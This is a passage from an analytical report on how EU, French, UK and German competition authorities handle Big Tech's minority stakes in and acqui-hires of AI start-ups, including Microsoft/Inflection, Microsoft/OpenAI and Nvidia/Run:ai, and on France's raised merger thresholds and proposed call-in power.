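When Vestager closed the merger review, she turned the Commission to antitrust law, which does not require control. The Commission had already sent formal questions about AI to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March 2024. It was now sending follow-up questions about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI to learn whether exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission would also question Microsoft's rivals. A Microsoft spokesman said the company was ready to answer any further questions,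 ABC News reported in *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

The Commission has not announced any result, and its questions do not appear to have led to formal proceedings. The companies have since removed much of what it asked about, as OpenAI is no longer limited to Azure.

The Commission took a different approach in June 2026, when it said that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated under the DMA, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services. In the first proposal of its 2024 opinion, the Autorité had similarly asked the Commission to consider designating companies that offer AI models through cloud catalogues. Designation would regulate the cloud services directly, without anyone having to decide whether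 Microsoft controls OpenAI.

### What authorities can do without control

Competition authorities can still act against a stake that gives no control. The main precedent is a 1987 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, known as *Philip Morris*. The tobacco company Philip Morris had acquired 30.8% of the shares in its competitor Rothmans, but only 24.9% of the votes. The Commission accepted the deal. Two other competitors, British American Tobacco and R.J. Reynolds, challenged that decision and lost.

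The Court held that buying a stake in a competitor is not anticompetitive in itself. But the stake may serve as "an instrument for influencing the commercial conduct" of the companies and so restrict competition. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the Court said this could happen, for example, if the investor gains control of the other company's commercial conduct, legally or in practice, or if the agreement provides for commercial cooperation or allows the investor to strengthen its position later and take control.

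Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral both provide for commercial cooperation, so they fit the judgment better than they fit merger control. An authority would still have to prove that the cooperation restricted competition. To show an abuse, it would also have to prove that the investor was dominant and that the stake gave it at least some influence over the other company's commercial policy. The CMA's findings suggest that influence would be easier to prove in OpenAI's case. Dominance would be harder, because in 2024 the Autorité thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about market power in generative AI.

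In November 1992, a year after the French opinion on the Gillette deal, the European Commission found that Gillette had abused its dominant position by acquiring its interest in Eemland. It ordered Gillette to give up its equity interest and its claims as a creditor, even though the stake carried no voting rights. Regulators can therefore use the rules on abuse of dominance to undo an investment of this kind. But Gillette was already dominant in razors, and Wilkinson was its leading competitor in a mature market. Dominance and competition between the two companies would be much less certain in an AI case.

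The Autorité also raised collective dominance, where several companies together hold a dominant position. An authority must show that links between the companies enable them to follow a common policy and largely ignore competitors and customers. The Autorité thought that investments by several companies in the same start-up could be such a link. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, but an authority would also have to show that they behave in the same way on the market and abuse their joint position. They compete for cloud customers and each sell their own models, so such a case looks difficult to build.

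A stake without control can also matter when its owner makes another purchase. In the 2022 Inovie case, the Autorité could take Inovie's planned stake in Synergibio into account because Inovie was buying Bio Pôle Antilles at the same time, and the plan was certain enough to affect competition there. The European Commission had done something similar when the French supermarket groups Carrefour and Promodès merged. Carrefour held 42% of the company that controlled Cora, a competing chain, and agreed to sell the stake to get the merger cleared. An authority could likewise consider Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and demand its sale, but only if it were reviewing another Microsoft purchase, such as that of a second AI developer.

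The EU's revision of its merger guidelines, which the Commission began in May 2025 and planned to finish in late 2026, does not fill this gap. The guidelines explain how the Commission assesses the effects of a merger it is already reviewing. The existing 2004 version already treats significant cross-shareholdings between competitors as a reason for closer scrutiny, and new wording could give such stakes more weight. But the EU's Merger Regulation defines control, and guidelines cannot change the regulation. To make companies notify stakes that give no control, the EU would have to amend it, as the Commission suggested in 2014 before shelving the idea.

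## Hiring a start-up's team, and deals too small to be notified

A large technology company can also take over a start-up's work by hiring the people who do it. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of Inflection AI, an American start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft offered jobs to most of the other staff, who numbered about 70 in all, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.

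Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, according to Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) breaks this down into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue Microsoft for hiring its staff. Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money. The company still exists but has moved into a different business.

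Lawyers call hiring a start-up's team an acqui-hire. Microsoft hired employees from Inflection but bought no shares in it, so an authority has to decide whether a group of employees can count as an acquired business, rather than assess the size of a stake.

### Three legal routes in the French opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence discussed the Inflection deal briefly in its 2024 opinion, along with Microsoft's short-lived hiring of Sam Altman. It thought merger control might apply, but did not decide whether the Inflection deal was a merger. It cited the Bundeskartellamt's Andreas Mundt, who had compared the deal to a 2017 German case in which CTS Eventim hired agents from Four Artists, a rival in the concert business, and the agents' artists followed them.

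The Autorité could also treat mass hiring as an abuse of a dominant position if a dominant company did it to exclude competitors, but the Autorité would first have to prove that the company was dominant. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a developer that loses its team may be unable to train a competitive model.

Finally, the start-up can sue for damages in the civil courts for unfair competition. It has to show that the other company recruited its staff unfairly and disrupted its business. The Autorité called this remedy "tried-and-tested", and it suits a start-up that loses its team against its will. It does not help in a case like Inflection's, where the start-up agreed to the deal and accepted $30 million not to sue.

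The Autorité also warned against restrictions that would unduly limit employees' freedom to change jobs. The companies it consulted had raised no particular concerns about such restrictions, so it only recommended vigilance.

Cœuré has said little in his own name about acqui-hires, and his remarks on small deals have been more general. In July 2023, before the Inflection deal, he told a conference in Rhodes that "the starting point of our discussion today is not a pretty one" (Cœuré, 2023, *Merger Policy in Dynamic Industries and Ecosystems*). He was introducing the problem of jurisdiction, meaning which deals an authority is allowed to review. This problem largely determined what happened to the Inflection case.

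### The CMA treats the team as a business

The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 after finding that it was a merger. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a company's activities. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is at the core of the business. Hiring such a team could be enough for a merger even without other assets. Microsoft had also obtained the licence, which allowed the team to carry on with its existing plans.

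The CMA used the share-of-supply test to establish a link to the UK. It found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, with Inflection adding at most five percentage points. This figure included ChatGPT, which the CMA treated as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi would probably have fallen short of 25%.

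The CMA saw little risk to competition. Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors and had a reputation for emotional intelligence, but it had very few British users and had failed to attract more. Competitors did not regard it as a serious threat and could easily copy its features if customers wanted them. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than those of established suppliers.

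Microsoft argued publicly that hiring talent promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger. It informed the European Commission of the deal under the DMA but disputed that the deal was a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?* Its argument about hiring is reasonable for ordinary recruitment, which makes employers compete on pay and conditions, but less convincing when the new employer pays the old one $650 million and takes almost the whole team.

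### Seven countries ask the Commission to step in

The Commission agreed with the CMA that the deal was a merger. In a statement of 18 September 2024, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), it said Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. Inflection had announced on the day of the deal that it would change its focus. But the companies' turnover was below the EU thresholds, and no member state had received a notification either.

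The Commission therefore invited member states to refer the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows them to refer deals without an EU dimension. Seven did, including the Netherlands. The Dutch authority, the ACM, explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it was worried about the loss of an innovative newcomer. It believed that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, whereas the CMA thought Pi had struggled to grow. The CMA had seen both companies' internal documents, so its account is probably more reliable, though it was looking mainly at British users.

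A judgment in another case then stopped the Commission from going further. In 2021 the Autorité had asked the Commission to review Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail is an American developer of cancer tests. Grail had no sales in the EU, and France could not have reviewed the deal itself. Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the French request, and the Commission accepted it. Illumina challenged that decision in court.

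In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité called the Commission's policy on such referrals "an appropriate response" to harmful deals that fall below the thresholds. It also noted that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had concluded that the policy was unlawful, and said the issue would have to be reconsidered if the judges agreed. The judges did agree, ruling on 3 September 2024 that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that they also said the Commission could not encourage national authorities to make such requests. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the Inflection case without assessing its effects.

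The ruling was also a defeat for the Autorité de la concurrence, which had made the original request. In a statement the same day, the Autorité said it remained committed to tackling "mergers that may harm competition in innovative sectors".

Germany also considered whether it could review the Inflection deal under its own law. Companies must notify some mergers there if the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt found in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that the hiring and the licence amounted to a takeover and that the price was high enough. But Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case on 29 November 2024.

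Becker, Bien and Doganoglu (2025), in *Microsoft/Inflection*, report that German officials had discussed counting users a start-up was very likely to gain later. This would suit AI start-ups better, because a large company may want to hire the team before the product becomes popular. The US Federal Trade Commission began looking at Microsoft's deal with Inflection in June 2024 and had not announced a result by March 2025.

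### The deals that followed

Large technology companies went on making similar deals. Haekens describes four of them:

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Who moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | The co-founders and two-thirds of the staff | $25 million for a licence; at least $330 million in total, according to the press |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Both founders and 30 of 130 employees | $2.7 billion, including a licence |
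| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | The chief executive and a few top researchers | $14 billion for a 49% stake |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | The founders and the core technical team | $2.4 billion, including a licence |

American authorities reportedly asked questions about the Adept and Character.AI deals, but no European authority appears to have ruled on any of the four deals. Meta's deal combined hiring with a large minority stake, so an authority would have to consider both. Windsurf's remaining 250 employees were left without their leaders until Cognition, another AI start-up, bought the company.

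Some of these deals would be harder to treat as mergers than Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Haekens explains that under the Commission's guidance, assets count only if they form a business with a market presence and its own turnover. Inflection had a product, and nearly everyone who built it moved to Microsoft. Google took less than a quarter of Character.AI's staff, and the rest kept the start-up running. But Character.AI stopped developing its own models because it could not afford to, so Google may have removed a competitor without hiring most of its people.

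The Commission has signalled that it wants to look at such deals. Olivier Guersent, who was about to retire as head of its competition department, told Reuters in July 2025 that acqui-hires might soon face the scrutiny they had avoided. *Big Tech’s acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says* (Foo, 2025) quotes him as saying that it is "important to preserve effective competition". His comment was a forecast, and the turnover thresholds that stopped the Inflection review are still in place.

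It is also unclear what an authority could do if it found a harmful acqui-hire. Blocking the deal would prevent people from accepting better-paid jobs. Becker and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have lent some former Inflection staff to a competitor for a fee, perhaps for three years. This would be hard to enforce because employees can resign. Their other suggestions, such as making the buyer license the team's future technology on fair terms or drop non-compete clauses, look more practical.

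### Review after the deal: Towercast and Doctolib

Without the Article 22 route, the Autorité can still use the rules on anticompetitive conduct. The Court of Justice confirmed this in its *Towercast* judgment of 16 March 2023, which arose from a French case. TDF, the dominant company in television transmission, had bought a smaller rival, Itas, in a deal below the notification thresholds. Another rival, Towercast, complained, and the Autorité rejected the complaint because it thought merger law alone applied to takeovers. The Court disagreed, and held that an authority can examine such a purchase as an abuse of a dominant position. The purchase must substantially impede competition, to the point that the only companies left are ones whose behaviour depends on the dominant company, so making that company bigger is not enough by itself.

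The Autorité de la concurrence first applied the idea in decision 24-D-05 of 2 May 2024, in a case about the collection and processing of dead animals. Its investigators had accused Akiolis, Saria and Verdannet of dividing up territory by selling parts of their businesses to each other. The companies argued that *Towercast* covered only abuse of dominance. The Autorité held that it could also examine small mergers under the ban on anticompetitive agreements, but it dismissed the case. This could matter for AI partnerships because the Autorité doesn't have to prove that either company is dominant. It must instead prove an unlawful agreement, such as a plan to share out customers.

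The Autorité de la concurrence imposed the first fine on 6 November 2025, when it ordered Doctolib to pay €4.665 million for abusing its dominant position. Most of the fine was for exclusivity clauses and tying one product to another, and only €50,000 was for the purchase of MonDocteur, Doctolib's main competitor, in July 2018. The Autorité relied on internal documents showing that Doctolib wanted to remove MonDocteur as a competitor, but kept this part of the fine low because the law had been unclear before *Towercast*. Doctolib said it would appeal.

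The Doctolib decision came more than seven years after the purchase. By then an authority has little chance of restoring the competitor, and a €50,000 fine would not deter any company from buying one. Future fines could be much higher now that the law is clearer. But the Autorité would have found it hard to prove that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was an abuse. Doctolib was a dominant company buying its closest rival, whereas Microsoft was not clearly dominant in chatbots, and the CMA did not consider Inflection's chatbot, Pi, a serious competitor.

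### The thresholds rise

On 1 September 2026 France raised its notification thresholds. The threshold for the companies' combined worldwide turnover rose from €150 million to €250 million, and the threshold for French turnover, which at least two of the companies must each meet, rose from €50 million to €80 million. The Autorité de la concurrence had asked for the change. Its *Adoption of the Economic Life Simplification Bill* (2026) said that the general thresholds dated from 2004 and that nominal GDP had grown by 65% by the end of 2023. The increases of 67% and 60% roughly match that growth. The Autorité expected the change to reduce notifications by 20% to 30%, and wanted to spend the time saved on more harmful deals, including predatory acquisitions.

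Suppose Microsoft buys all of an AI start-up with €1 million in French sales. The two companies easily pass the worldwide test, and Microsoft passes the French one, but the start-up does not. It would have needed €50 million in French sales under the old rules and needs €80 million now, so Microsoft does not have to notify the deal under either set of rules. The change matters more for an AI company with higher sales. If the start-up had €60 million in French sales, Microsoft would have had to notify the purchase in August 2026 but not in September.

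### The French call-in project

A call-in power would let the Autorité choose to review a merger below the notification thresholds. In January 2025 it consulted the public on three options: a targeted call-in power, a duty to notify small deals for companies whose market power an authority had already established (for instance by designating them as gatekeepers), and continued reliance on after-the-fact review. The Autorité backed the targeted power in April 2025 and confirmed this position in January 2026.

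Businesses object that a call-in power creates legal uncertainty. They can check their turnover before signing a contract, but they can't know whether an authority will take an interest in the deal. Growing companies also benefit from the thresholds. At a round table published in *Concurrence vs. souveraineté* (Delaunay and Portmann, 2026), the legal director of the French financial start-up Qonto said the company was quite happy to be below the thresholds because it could complete acquisitions quickly.

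The Autorité responds that it would use the power only in selected cases and within set limits. It supported a joint statement of 24 June 2026 in which the EU's competition authorities called for clear conditions on which types of deal could be called in and how long authorities would have to do so. Eleven countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) already had such powers and 12 more were considering them, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Joint Statement by the European Competition Network (ECN)* (2026).

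Companies lack complete certainty under the present system either way. Option Finance's *Il faut trouver le bon équilibre entre concurrence et compétitivité*, an interview with Cœuré from autumn 2026, notes in its introduction that small deals can now be checked after completion. This happened to Doctolib seven years after it made an acquisition. A call-in power with a deadline of a few months would be more predictable, but only if the Autorité then stopped pursuing old deals under *Towercast*, which it has not promised to do.

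France does not appear to have adopted the call-in power by December 2026. In June the Autorité was still discussing it with the government and other public bodies. Delaunay and Portmann's introduction refers to an "extension" of the Autorité's call-in power, but the Autorité had presented the project as separate from the April 2026 law that raised the thresholds. Merger control has become stricter in one area, which does not concern AI start-ups. On 30 November the Autorité de la concurrence's *Un plus grand nombre d’opérations de concentration dans le commerce de détail* (2026) announced that more retail mergers in France's overseas territories would need the authority's approval.

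### Nvidia and Run:ai: a call-in power at work

Italy has had a call-in power since 2022 and has used it on an AI deal. In April 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips between tasks. The deal fell below Italy's thresholds, but the Italian authority called it in and referred it to the Commission under Article 22. The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October 2024, less than two months after the *Illumina/Grail* ruling. It could do so because Italy, unlike the countries that had referred Inflection, had the power to review the deal itself. In December the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions, finding that customers would still have compatible alternatives.

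Nvidia nevertheless challenged the referral before the EU's General Court. It argued that the Commission's acceptance of the referral went against *Illumina/Grail* and the principle of legal certainty, because companies could not predict when a national authority would call in a deal. The French businesses raised the same objection, which applies even to a deal that the Commission eventually clears.

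Call-in powers also vary by country. McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL* notes that the Irish authority expected to use its power only for deals with a specific impact on Ireland, which would rule out many AI deals. Some other countries require a minimum market share, which a start-up with no local sales cannot meet.

If France adopts the call-in power, the Autorité could call in a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, or refer it to the Commission, however little the start-up earned in France. It would still have to show that the deal was a merger. Microsoft's investment in Mistral gave Microsoft no decisive influence, so the Autorité could not call in that deal, even if it had serious concerns about the cloud contract. To allow that, the French parliament would have to extend the law to stakes and contracts that give an investor less than control.
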